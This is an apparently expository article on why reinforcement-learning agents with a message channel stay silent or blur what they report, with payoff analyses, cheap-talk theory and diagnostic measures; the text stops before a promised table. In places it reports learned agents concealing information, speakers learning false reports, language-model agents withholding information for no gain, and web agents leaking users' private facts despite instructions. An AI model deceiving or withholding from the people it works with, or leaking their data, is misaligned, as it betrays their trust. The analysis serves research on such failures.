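# Learned agents that refuse to communicate: causes, tests and remedies

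## What it means for a learned agent to refuse to communicate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. The agents rarely all observe the same things. For example, one delivery robot may have passed a blocked corridor that another is heading for, or one bargaining program may have the buyer's price limit while the other has the seller's. Designers therefore often give agents a channel for messages, expecting them to share information whenever doing so would increase their combined reward. But even after long training, the agents may send nothing, or send messages that carry no information, so the uninformed agent keeps guessing.

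Engineers tend to say that an agent refuses to communicate when it has private information that would improve another agent's choice, but the other agent doesn't receive it. The agent with the information is the speaker, and the other is the listener. The phrase covers cases that otherwise have little in common. They differ in whether the speaker could have informed the listener at all, and in how much reward it would have earned by doing so.

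### Learning to talk by reward

An agent chooses its actions and messages by a policy, a rule that leads from what the agent has observed to what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network whose weights start at random values. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that behaviour followed by higher reward becomes more likely. Under REINFORCE, which Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe as by far the most popular method in this field, the agent samples an action from its policy, plays on, and adds up the rewards that follow. It then shifts its weights to make that action more likely, in proportion to the sum. On average the shift follows

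∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect after taking it. When two agents train together, each runs this procedure on its own reward at the same time, so each adapts to a partner that is itself changing.

A message channel gives an agent additional actions. Lowe and colleagues divide an agent's actions into environment actions, which affect the world and the rewards, and communication actions, which only appear in the other agent's observations at the next step. A message can therefore change the speaker's reward only through how the listener responds. If the listener ignores the channel, the speaker gets the same reward whichever message it sends, so training has no basis for favoring one message over another.

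In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes a game small enough to show the whole process. The speaker sees whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely. The listener sees nothing and must name the state. Both earn 1 if the listener is right and 0 if it is wrong. With the channel closed, the listener guesses and each agent earns 0.5 on average, which is the no-communication baseline for judging any sharing. With two symbols available, the speaker can send X for A and Y for B, the listener can name the matching state, and both earn 1.

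Nobody tells the agents which symbol stands for which state. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of such experiments, explain that the symbols have no meaning when training begins and acquire one only through play. In the two-state game the arithmetic is short. Suppose the speaker follows the code "X for A, Y for B" with probability ½ + e, and the listener reads the symbols by that code with probability ½ + d. The listener then names the right state with probability ½ + 2ed. If d is zero, no change in e earns the speaker anything, and if e is zero the listener gains nothing by reacting. Chance has to push both numbers off zero in the same direction before reward can amplify them. (If both go negative the agents end up with the swapped code, X for B, which serves just as well.)

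What counts as refusing to communicate also depends on how the channel is built. Some systems pass a continuous vector instead of discrete symbols, so the learning signal can run backwards through the message from listener to speaker. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that this in effect turns the two agents into one large network. CommNet, an early design of this sort, broadcasts every agent's internal state to all the others at every step. *When to Communicate* (2026) points out that such a design does not suit settings where sharing may hurt the sender. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate with which each agent chooses at each step whether to transmit. The agent's own reward trains that choice, so it can reinforce silence as it would any other action.

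### Cheap talk and grounded messages

Most experiments on learned communication use cheap talk. Lazaridou and Baroni, following the economists Farrell and Rabin, define this as communication in which sending a message does not itself lower the sender's payoff, the message isn't binding, and the sender can lie. Work on language-model agents uses much the same definition. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds the standard result that cheap talk can convey information when the parties' interests are close enough, but that there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them.

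Babbling is a stable situation in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. It is stable because neither agent can do better by changing alone, which is the case of e = d = 0 above. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training run that ends with an unused channel may have converged correctly, but on the poorer of two stable outcomes. In that case, a bigger channel would not help.

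A grounded message has a meaning fixed in advance by the rules of the game, so the agents don't have to learn it. Offers are the usual example. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. An offer of [3, 4, 0] meant that the proposer would keep three peppers, four cherries and no strawberries, and if the partner accepted, the environment carried out the division. The agents could also send strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding and had no meaning until the agents gave them a use.

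Offers in that game are both binding and grounded, but a message can be grounded without being binding. A sensor reading sent in a fixed format has a settled meaning, yet the sender may still falsify it. Separately, sending a message can have drawbacks even without an explicit fee. Garrido-Merchán lists some of them: it uses up limited bandwidth, takes a turn in which the agent could have moved, or causes delay. Messages with such drawbacks are no longer cheap talk, and an agent may have good reason to send fewer of them.

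### The forms silence takes

Silence means any behaviour that leaves the listener no better informed at the moment it has to choose. Put as probability, the listener's best estimate of what the speaker knows is the same after the message as before it. An empty channel is only the most obvious case:

- The speaker sends no message. It may have a gate for this, or an explicit "do not communicate" action.
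- The speaker sends the same message whatever it has seen, which game theorists call pooling. The self-interested agents of Cao and colleagues mostly repeated a single symbol.
- The speaker sends varied messages that have no statistical connection with what it has seen. The traffic looks busy in a log and is worth nothing.
- The speaker sends an informative message after the listener has already acted.

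An agent that lies consistently is still communicating. If the speaker says B whenever the state is A, and A whenever it is B, a listener that is still training will learn to reverse the messages, and the pair will share a code with the labels swapped. A coarse report also communicates, since "somewhere in the north" narrows down the state for the listener.

Communication can also fail because the listener ignores the messages. Lowe and colleagues use the term positive signalling when a speaker's messages depend statistically on what it has seen or will do, and positive listening when a listener's behaviour changes with the message. They trained agents whose messages gave information about their own next action but had no effect on the partner. Such a pair does as poorly as one with a silent speaker, even though its speaker is not withholding anything.

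### Four situations that people call cooperative

Calling a game "cooperative" may mean that both agents would gain from sharing information, or only that sharing would raise the sum of their rewards. The invented payoffs below distinguish these possibilities.

| Situation | Silence (speaker, listener) | Sharing (speaker, listener) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both gain | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 10 → 16 |
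| 2. The speaker loses | 8, 1 | 6, 7 | 9 → 13 |
| 3. The speaker is indifferent | 5, 2 | 5, 8 | 7 → 13 |
| 4. The speaker is at risk | speaker gets 4 | speaker gets 6 if treated fairly, 2 if exploited | depends on the listener |

Where both agents gain, sharing raises each agent's reward from 5 to 8. Silence therefore lowers the speaker's reward by 3, with no benefit in return. If the silence persists anyway, the speaker's reward in this game cannot be sustaining it, and one should look at how the training went. The two-state game above has this structure. It also has a common payoff, meaning that all agents receive the same reward.

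In the case where the speaker loses by communicating, its own reward falls from 8 to 6 while the total rises from 9 to 13. An observer who looks only at the total will see the speaker's silence as a failure of cooperation. But a learning rule that is working properly, raising the probability of whatever earned more, will teach this speaker to stay silent.

A payment can change that. If the listener pays the speaker an amount t after receiving the information, the speaker ends with 6 + t and the listener with 7 − t. Without sharing, they would have 8 and 1, so any payment between 2 and 6 makes sharing better for both. A payment of 4 divides the gain equally, leaving the speaker with 10 instead of 8 and the listener with 3 instead of 1.

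Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the weaker Kaldor-Hicks standard, which a change meets if it would be a Pareto improvement after a hypothetical transfer from the better off. Sharing at 6 and 7 meets only the weaker standard. A hypothetical transfer doesn't help a learned agent, because training responds to the reward the agent actually receives. If the listener could transfer some of its reward but doesn't, the speaker still gets 6.

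When the speaker is indifferent, it earns 5 whether or not it shares its information, while sharing raises the listener's reward from 2 to 8. Sharing is a Pareto improvement, but even a capable learner may not share, because nothing in the speaker's reward favours it. If the expected reward is the same for every message, the REINFORCE update averages to zero over those messages, and the policy stays near where it started or drifts with the noise of training. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game of this type for language models, and some of the models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

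Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of agent under three reward schemes, which comes close to a controlled comparison of these payoffs. Predators with limited vision search a grid for a stationary prey. A predator loses 0.05 at every step until it finds the prey, then receives a reward at every step until the episode ends. When one predator has reached the prey and its partner is still searching, they receive 0.05 and −0.05 a step. If the first predator guides its partner to the prey, the cooperative scheme gives each of them 0.10 a step from then on. The mixed scheme gives each 0.05, so the first predator's reward doesn't change. The competitive scheme gives each 0.025, so the first predator loses half its reward even though the pair's total rises from 0 to 0.05.

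The agents' learned gates follow these numbers fairly well. The predators transmitted almost all the time under the cooperative scheme, but not always under the mixed scheme. Under the competitive scheme they transmitted rarely, mostly while still searching, when pooling observations helps everyone find the prey sooner, and they stopped once they had reached it. These results come from one architecture on small tasks, but the agents were otherwise alike, so the reward is the most likely cause of the difference.

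In the same experiments, the prey could also communicate, but under every scheme it learned not to. It received a reward of 0.05 a step until a predator reached it and nothing afterwards. If it revealed its position to a lone predator, it would lose 0.05 a step while the predator's reward would rise from −0.05 to 0.05, so their total reward would increase. Few people would call the prey uncooperative for hiding, so an increase in total reward is a very weak reason to expect an agent to communicate.

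Studies often report only the agents' combined result. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models with fully compatible goals reached 56.8% joint efficiency without messages and 87.2% with them. This is a proper use of a no-communication baseline and strong evidence that talking helped the pairs. When goals conflict, though, each agent needs its own baseline, because a joint figure is not enough to determine whether the speaker gained or lost by helping its partner.

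The speaker at risk gets 4 if it stays silent, 6 if it shares and the listener treats it fairly, and 2 if it shares and the listener exploits what it has learned. If p is the probability of fair treatment, the expected payoff from sharing is 6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 4p, which exceeds 4 only when p is above one half. For other payoffs, the threshold is the loss from exploitation, compared with staying silent, divided by the difference between the good and bad results of sharing, which here is 2/4.

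The listener's payoff affects that sum only through p. If the listener gets a higher payoff from exploitation than from fairness, and nothing prevents it from exploiting the speaker, training will push it towards exploitation. A speaker that shared early on will then learn to stop. Dafoe and colleagues call this a commitment problem, an inability to make credible promises or threats. Both agents might prefer the outcome in which the speaker shares and the listener is fair, but they can still fail to reach it because the listener cannot bind itself to be fair, and cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

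### Candidate explanations

Four explanations of a silent speaker deserve a hearing, and more than one can be true of the same agent.

Strategic concealment is silence by an agent that can inform its partner but has learned to withhold information because doing so earns it more reward. The term fits cases where sharing would hurt the speaker or be too risky. Garrido-Merchán goes further and writes that the information an action reveals to others is a disadvantage to the agent "whenever the others can use it". That is too broad, since in the two-state game the speaker gains only because the listener uses the information. Revealing information is a disadvantage only when the listener's use of it hurts the speaker. Two agents that never developed a shared code cannot inform each other, so their silence is not strategic concealment, even if their payoffs would have rewarded concealment had they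 developed one.

A failure to learn a signal occurs when the speaker stays silent because training never found a shared code, although it would gain from one. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* describes how this can happen even when both agents would benefit. The speaker may send X, send Y or not communicate, and sending carries a small penalty. If the penalty were 0.1 in the two-state game, the speaker would earn 0.9 with a working code. Before any code exists, it would earn 0.4 on average by sending a message and 0.5 by staying silent. The speaker therefore learns that communication is useless before the symbols might have gained a meaning by chance.

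Silence may also benefit both agents, in which case it needs no remedy. The listener may already see what the speaker sees, or sending the message may use up a turn that is worth more to the pair than the information. In the two-state game, if communicating lowered each agent's reward by 0.6, the loss would exceed the 0.5 that a perfect code adds, and the pair would do better staying silent.

The last candidate is habit carried over from earlier training. A policy that learned to keep quiet among competitors may stay quiet when its designers move it to a task where communicating would help, at least until new rewards change its behaviour. Singh and colleagues saw a related effect in prey that shared network weights with the predators. Under the cooperative scheme, where the predators were learning to transmit, the prey transmitted at first and took longer to fall silent. The prey learned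 to keep quiet easily when the predators were learning to do so too. This is only indirect evidence for a habit of silence that outlasts a change of task, because the carry-over was between agents and mostly favoured communication.

None of these explanations requires conscious intent. "Refuse" and "strategic" describe what a policy was rewarded for. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) shows that even a very simple learner can withhold information. Its speaker is a table of numbers with one entry for each pair of an observation and a message, and it has no model of the listener. After each message, the corresponding entry moves towards the payoff received, and the speaker sends messages with higher entries more often. When the two agents' interests coincide, the speaker learns to send informative messages even if its messages initially carry no information. In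 simulations where the speaker does better if the listener overestimates the state, it typically ends up sending the same message for every state above some threshold, so the listener cannot tell exactly how high the state is.

Dafoe and colleagues similarly define an agent's "understanding" of others to include behaviour that has adapted to them without deliberate reasoning. Calling an agent's silence strategic therefore means claiming that, during training, the agent had a way to inform its partner and would have kept using it if silence had not brought a higher reward.

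## Checking that information is being withheld

The first step in checking whether a speaker is withholding information is to show that it has information the listener lacks, that the listener would choose better with that information, and that the information doesn't already reach the listener by another route. An empty message log isn't enough, because the speaker may know nothing useful or the listener may already know what the speaker knows. The next step is to find where the information stops, which may be at the speaker or the listener.

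### Closed, open and forced channels

Rewards can settle much of this if one trains the same agents on the same task under three conditions. In the closed condition there is no channel. In the open condition the channel works as designed. In the forced condition the experimenter writes the speaker's true private observation into the listener's input, whatever the speaker sends. If R is the listener's average reward, then

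R(forced) − R(closed) = what the information is worth to the listener

R(forced) − R(open) = what the listener is still missing.

For a listener paid like the one in the two-state game, the results might look like this:

| Closed | Open | Forced | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Useful information is not getting through |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The channel works |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The listener already has what it needs |
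| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The information doesn't help, or the listener never learned to use it |

Only the top row justifies going on to ask why the speaker is silent.

Each condition needs its own training run. Lowe and colleagues advise against training once with the channel open and then blanking the messages. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a listener that has never received a blank message may fail when it gets one, even if the messages it was trained on were worthless. The same applies to the forced condition, because a listener trained without the true observation has not learned to use it.

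The forced message should also contain only what the speaker knows when the message is sent. Otherwise the comparison counts information the speaker did not have as withheld.

Experimenters should record each agent's reward separately. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* describes a foraging game in which one agent, the "Tyrant", can penalize the others. The usual reward measures barely distinguished the resulting population from one in which all agents had equal powers.

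If a forced run would take too much time or compute, a rough calculation can show whether the listener's ignorance matters. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the listener has H bits of uncertainty about which of n actions is best, it will choose wrongly with probability at least (H − 1) / log₂ n. With eight equally likely actions, the bound is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67, and the true error rate is 0.875. With two, the bound is zero, although the listener is wrong half the time. The bound can therefore reveal a serious problem in a large game, but a low bound in a small game doesn't rule one out.

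### When the listener already knows

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) gives a clear example of agents that are silent but aren't withholding information. Two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots used in teaching, had to find a patch of food in a square arena one metre across. Their floor sensors detected the food only when they drove over it. Each robot could emit a one-bit signal, and its partner perceived the signal's direction and strength. A genetic algorithm selected and mutated the robots' neural-network controllers for 150 generations. Like reinforcement learning, this method favours whatever scores well. The score was the share of time spent on the food, averaged over both robots, so neither could gain by keeping the other away.

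In three runs without further help, the robots scored 0.588, 0.574 and 0.600, with quite different signalling habits. In one run, a robot signalled 96.3% of the time when on the food and 1.3% of the time when off it, so the signal meant roughly "food here". In another, the robots never signalled. In the remaining run, they signalled almost constantly when away from the food, which let each robot steer by the other's position.

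Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that showed the direction and proximity of the food. Signalling fell below 1.5% by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90. The final robots scored 0.928 whether the signal worked normally, was off, or arrived from a random direction. A robot on the food had nothing to tell its partner that the partner couldn't already get from the compass, but an engineer who saw only the logs would find two robots that shared a goal and had a working channel, yet never signalled.

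Only one run used the compass, so the result could be partly due to chance. One of the three ordinary runs also ended in silence. The compass run is persuasive mainly because a signal could have improved its score so little.

The compass is not a suitable forced condition for the ordinary robots because it points to the food from the first second, before either robot has found it. A partner could pass on the location only after getting there. The ordinary robots averaged 0.587, so comparing them with the compass condition would wrongly value the information at 0.34.

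The silent run also shows that comparing scores with the channel on and off isn't enough to tell whether robots have anything useful to communicate. When Montes-Gonzalez evolved robots in a larger arena, one run again ended without signals and scored 0.387 with the channel on and 0.389 with it off. In another run in the same arena, robots that signalled "food here" scored 0.551. The silent robots went without that information, although they shared a score and so had no motive to conceal it.

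### Information that leaks through actions

Listeners also learn from what speakers do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect apples in a grid world, and gave one of them extra reward for affecting what the others did. That agent learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple. When it moved, a partner could infer that an apple was present outside the partner's own field of view. The experiment had no message channel, but the movement worked as a one-bit message.

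Other researchers have built training methods around this effect. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, rewarded an agent for actions that helped its partner infer its private information. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) reserves "scouting actions", which either have no effect on the environment or all have the same effect, for agents to use as symbols.

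Agents can leak information even when instructed not to. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that browse the web for a user. An agent read a private fact on one site, such as the user's trade union, and then did a task on another site, under instructions not to reveal personal details. The second site offered options that matched particular facts, such as registering through the union, and a general option that revealed nothing. Agents that had read a private fact chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions.

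Their test for a leak carries over to any pair of agents. Let S be the private fact, O the action that others can see, and V everything the observer already knows. Information leaks if, for some pair of possible facts s and s′,

Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v).

A single choice that seems to reveal a secret doesn't show that the agent is leaking it, because the agent might prefer that option whatever the secret is. Shahriar and colleagues therefore varied the secret and also tested agents that had no secret. With learned agents, one can similarly change only the speaker's private observation and see whether its visible actions change.

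Another check is to train a classifier to guess the private fact from everything the listener receives except messages. If it guesses well, the listener can get the information without messages, whether or not the speaker benefits from that. The listener may still not have learned to make the inference, so the forced condition remains necessary. The closed condition is also unreliable in this case, because the information can still reach the listener when messages are turned off. In a negotiation, for example, offers can reveal what the proposer wants, so closing the channel completely requires masking the offers as well.

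### Does the message depend on what the speaker knows?

Suppose the forced condition shows that useful information is missing. The next step is to look at the speaker's messages. Entropy measures how varied they are:

H(m) = −Σ p(m) log p(m).

It is zero if the speaker always sends the same symbol, and 1 bit if it sends two symbols equally often. But entropy cannot tell a code from noise. For that one also needs H(m | s), the variety that remains once the private fact s is known. The difference between them is the mutual information,

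I(m; s) = H(m) − H(m | s),

which is the number of bits the message gives about the fact. In the two-state game, three speakers would score as follows:

| Speaker | H(m) | H(m \| s) | I(m; s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between X and Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sends X for A and Y for B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information is zero both for a speaker that always sends the same message and for one that sends random messages. Entropy distinguishes the two, which matters for later diagnosis because the first speaker has settled on one symbol while the second never stopped sending random ones. Some existing measures would misread one of these cases. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how similar a speaker's messages are when the same type of event occurs. By that measure alone, a speaker that always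 sent the same message would get a perfect score.

Speaker consistency, which Jaques and colleagues introduced in a version scaled from 0 to 1, compares the message with the speaker's own action a instead of its private fact. Lowe and colleagues use the plain mutual information:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages, with probabilities estimated from counts in test games. SC is convenient because actions appear in every log, but it can miss honest reports, such as when a speaker tells its partner about a blocked corridor and then does something unrelated to it. I(m; s) is better for testing whether the speaker withholds a particular fact.

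Estimates of mutual information from finite samples tend to come out above zero. In 1,000 test games, Lowe and colleagues got estimates of up to 0.016 from purely random messages. Shuffling the recorded messages among the episodes and recalculating the estimate gives a suitable baseline.

### Does the listener react?

Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula as SC, except that a is the listener's next action. It can fail to detect that a listener is responding to messages when their meaning depends on the situation. For example, suppose X means "go left" in half of all situations and "go right" in the other half, and Y means the opposite of X in each. Across all situations, a listener that obeys every message goes left half the time after X and half the time after Y, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

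Lowe and colleagues treat a positive value as enough evidence that an agent is listening, which seems too lenient. If both agents see the same warning light, the speaker may announce it while the listener reacts to the light itself. The message and the action will then be correlated even if the listener ignores the message.

Causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids both problems by intervening. One freezes the situation, gives the listener each possible message in turn, and reads off the probabilities of its actions. With o for what the listener observes, the influence in one situation is

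CIC = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | m, o) log [ p(a | m, o) / p(a | o) ],

where p(a | o) is the listener's average behaviour over the messages, Σₘ p(m) p(a | m, o). The final figure is the average over many situations.

Suppose a listener at a junction goes left with probability 0.9 after message X and 0.3 after message Y. If the speaker sends both messages equally often, the listener goes left with probability 0.6 on average.

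- After X: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.526 − 0.200 = 0.326 bits.
- After Y: 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.4) = −0.300 + 0.565 = 0.265 bits.
- The average, and so the CIC, is 0.296 bits.

If the listener ignored the message, both lines would be zero. If it always went left after X and right after Y, the CIC would be 1 bit.

The CIC can mislead when the speaker is silent, because the formula weights each message by how often the speaker sends it. If this speaker always sent X, the average behaviour would be the behaviour after X, and the CIC would be zero even though the listener would still react to Y. A zero therefore doesn't prove that the listener is at fault. Repeating the calculation with equal weights on all messages avoids this problem and gives 0.296 bits again. That result still calls for caution, because a listener that never received Y in training may react to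 it arbitrarily.

CIC also doesn't measure whether the message is true or useful. If the speaker sends the results of coin tosses and the listener turns left or right depending on them, CIC is high even though the listener learns nothing about the world.

Averaging influence over a whole episode can also mislead. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10% of time steps. A speaker that informs its partner only at the few steps when it matters may look almost silent on average, so it makes sense to measure influence separately at the steps where the private information is relevant to the listener's choice.

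### Messages that track actions and change nothing

Lowe and colleagues showed that looking only at the speaker can be badly misleading. They trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a table gives the reward for each combination. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, and the agents had four, six or ten symbols respectively. In each round, one agent sent a symbol, the other replied, and then both acted simultaneously. The agents saw both reward tables and all messages from that round, but remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Their interests overlapped only partly.

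When the tables stayed fixed throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. They mostly settled on a single action each, or cycled between actions if their interests were opposed. The researchers then drew new random tables every round, which made the partner's action harder to predict. With this change, the messages carried information about the speaker's next action, and speaker consistency reached about 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 for the three table sizes. These values use natural logarithms, so a message that fully identified one of two equally likely actions would score 0.69. Plots of the policies also seemed to show an agent announcing its next move.

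But the listeners barely reacted. In the published CIC values, the stated minimum, which means no influence at all, is 1.386, 1.792 or 2.303 rather than zero. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols. The measured averages exceeded these minimums by only 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000. The value was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

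To find out where the pattern came from, Lowe and colleagues retrained the agents with parts of the system changed. The resulting speaker consistency was:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A random symbol replaces every message before delivery | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
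| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When messages were scrambled, they could not affect anyone's reward, yet the messages a speaker sent still tracked its actions as closely as before. Rewards also barely changed. In the smallest games, they were 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. The link between messages and actions mostly disappeared only when separate networks produced them.

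The speaker's messages were a by-product of how it chose its actions, because one network produced both. To choose well, the network's inner layers had to sort situations by the action they called for. The message output read from those same layers, so it tended to give different symbols for different actions even when its own weights were random and untrained. The same thing happened when the agents could remember the previous five rounds.

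The listeners didn't use this accidental information because it added little to the reward tables, which both agents could see. Lowe and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict an agent's action, and found that leaving out its message hardly reduced the classifiers' accuracy. As with the compass, the messages were largely redundant, so the experiment is not an example of withholding. It does show that meaningful-looking messages don't rule out withholding, since they may track the speaker's next move without revealing a more valuable fact.

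### Improvements since 2019

Later work has tried to separate the effect of receiving a message from the effect of what it contains. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied language models that pass internal numerical states to each other instead of text. Besides comparing a message with no message, they swapped in a message that the same sender had produced for a different problem. It has the usual form and about the same length, so the receiver isn't thrown by an unfamiliar input, but its content is irrelevant. If U is the average task score, then

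U(real) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(real) − U(other)].

The first bracket is the effect of getting any message, and the second is the value of the right content. The two can nearly cancel, making the channel look as if it does almost nothing. On a set of school mathematics problems, receiving messages lowered one small model's score by 1.00 percentage point overall. An irrelevant message lowered it by 6.17 points, and the right content raised it by 5.17. On harder problems, messages raised the same model's score by 15.00 points, and messages about another problem still raised it by 8.33.

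They also compared the sender's message with one the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of computation. This tests whether the sender contributes anything the receiver couldn't have worked out alone. On the school problems, the sender's message did 2.00 points worse than the receiver's own, a difference that could be chance. The samples were small (100 problems or fewer), so the method is more valuable than the figures. It should transfer easily to reinforcement learners, by replaying a message from another episode and leaving everything else unchanged.

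*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) uses a related "message rerun", which holds the task and earlier conversation fixed and records how a message changes the probability of each answer. This can detect an influence too weak to change the answer. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) scores a message by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. If a message raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, it scores one bit for each, or two in all. A misleading message would score negatively on this measure, even though it could score well on CIC.

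Information can also be true and still not matter. Calvano and colleagues therefore measure a speaker's messages by how much they improve the listener's choice. Their listener tries to match a number x between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its error. Its best choice after a message is the average of the values that message could stand for, so the measure is

U = 1 − (average squared error with messages) / (average squared error without them).

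U runs from 0 for useless messages to 1 for full disclosure. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the speaker sends one symbol for the two extremes and another for the three middle values. The message carries 0.97 bits about x, but the average value of x is 0.5 for either symbol, so the listener always chooses 0.5 and U is zero. A speaker could therefore pass a test based on mutual information while withholding everything the listener needs.

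All these measures are hard to interpret when the result is close to zero, because failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. Zhang and Emu set a margin of one percentage point in advance and accepted "no effect" only if the whole confidence interval fell inside it. None of their intervals did, even where the estimate was tiny. In the two-state game, the information is worth 0.5, so a difference under 0.025 might count as negligible. Showing that open and closed channels differ by less than that would take more than 3,000 test rounds in each condition. It would also take repeated training runs, because the e-puck experiments produced both signallers and silent robots from the same setup.

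## Working out who gains from silence

If useful information isn't getting through, the next step is to work out what each agent would earn if it did. The experimenter can make a first estimate from the closed and forced training runs, as long as the two agents' rewards were recorded separately. The speaker's reward in the forced condition minus its reward in the closed condition shows whether full disclosure would help or hurt the speaker on average.

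A speaker that loses by this measure has a reason to stay silent. But a speaker that gains may not keep reporting honestly either, because training compares the messages it can send in a given situation, rather than a policy of honesty with a policy of silence. In that situation, a false message may bring a higher reward than a true one.

### Checking whether honesty would last

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments with human subjects, give a small game in which this happens. There are three equally likely states, which only the speaker sees, and the listener chooses one of three actions. The payoffs (speaker first) are:

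| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 9, 5 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 5 | 8, 8 |

If the speaker reports the state truthfully and the listener takes the matching action, each earns 8. With the channel closed, the listener does best with action 1 or 2. Either action earns the listener 4.33 on average and the speaker 5.67. Full disclosure therefore makes both agents better off.

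Suppose the listener believes whatever it hears. In state 2, the speaker earns 8 by reporting "2" and 9 by reporting "1". In state 3, it earns 9 by reporting "2". Training will make those false reports more frequent until the listener stops trusting them. In one stable outcome, the speaker sends the same message in states 1 and 2 and a different message in state 3. The speaker then averages 8.33, more than under full honesty, and the listener averages 7.

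The same check works on trained agents. One takes the listener from the forced condition, which has learned to trust its input, and feeds it a false observation s′ when the true one is s. If R(s, s′) is the speaker's resulting reward, honest reporting can last only if

R(s, s) ≥ R(s, s′) for every pair of observations s and s′.

Any pair that breaks this rule shows which facts the speaker has reason to blur.

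### How bias limits cheap talk

The survey takes its name from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the paper that founded this line of theory. Crawford and Sobel studied how much a speaker can convey by cheap talk when its interests differ somewhat from the listener's. In the standard example, the speaker sees a number x, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the listener chooses a number y. The listener loses (y − x)² and the speaker loses (y − x − b)², so the listener does best at y = x and the speaker does best at y = x + b. The difference b is called the bias.

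Full honesty can't last if b is above zero. With b = 0.1 and a trusting listener, a speaker that saw 0.4 would report 0.5 and get the action it wants. The listener would learn to subtract something from each report, and the speaker would learn to add more.

A vaguer report can last. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the speaker divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval x lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired them. The theorem itself was correct.)

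Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of lecture slides on cheap talk, works out where the boundaries fall. A listener that knows only the interval chooses its midpoint. A speaker exactly on the boundary aₙ must do equally well with the midpoint below and the midpoint above, so the action it wants, aₙ + b, must lie halfway between them:

aₙ + b = ½ [ (aₙ₋₁ + aₙ)/2 + (aₙ + aₙ₊₁)/2 ].

Rearranging gives

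aₙ₊₁ − aₙ = (aₙ − aₙ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the speaker can use at most two. The length ℓ of the lowest interval then satisfies 2ℓ + 0.4 = 1, which puts the boundary at 0.3. The listener chooses 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one. A speaker that saw 0.3 wants the listener to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of those choices.

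Two messages require a value below 1, but at b = 0.25 the value is exactly 1, so the speaker conveys nothing at that bias or any higher one. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. U is the measure from Calvano and colleagues, which runs from 0 for useless messages to 1 for full disclosure.

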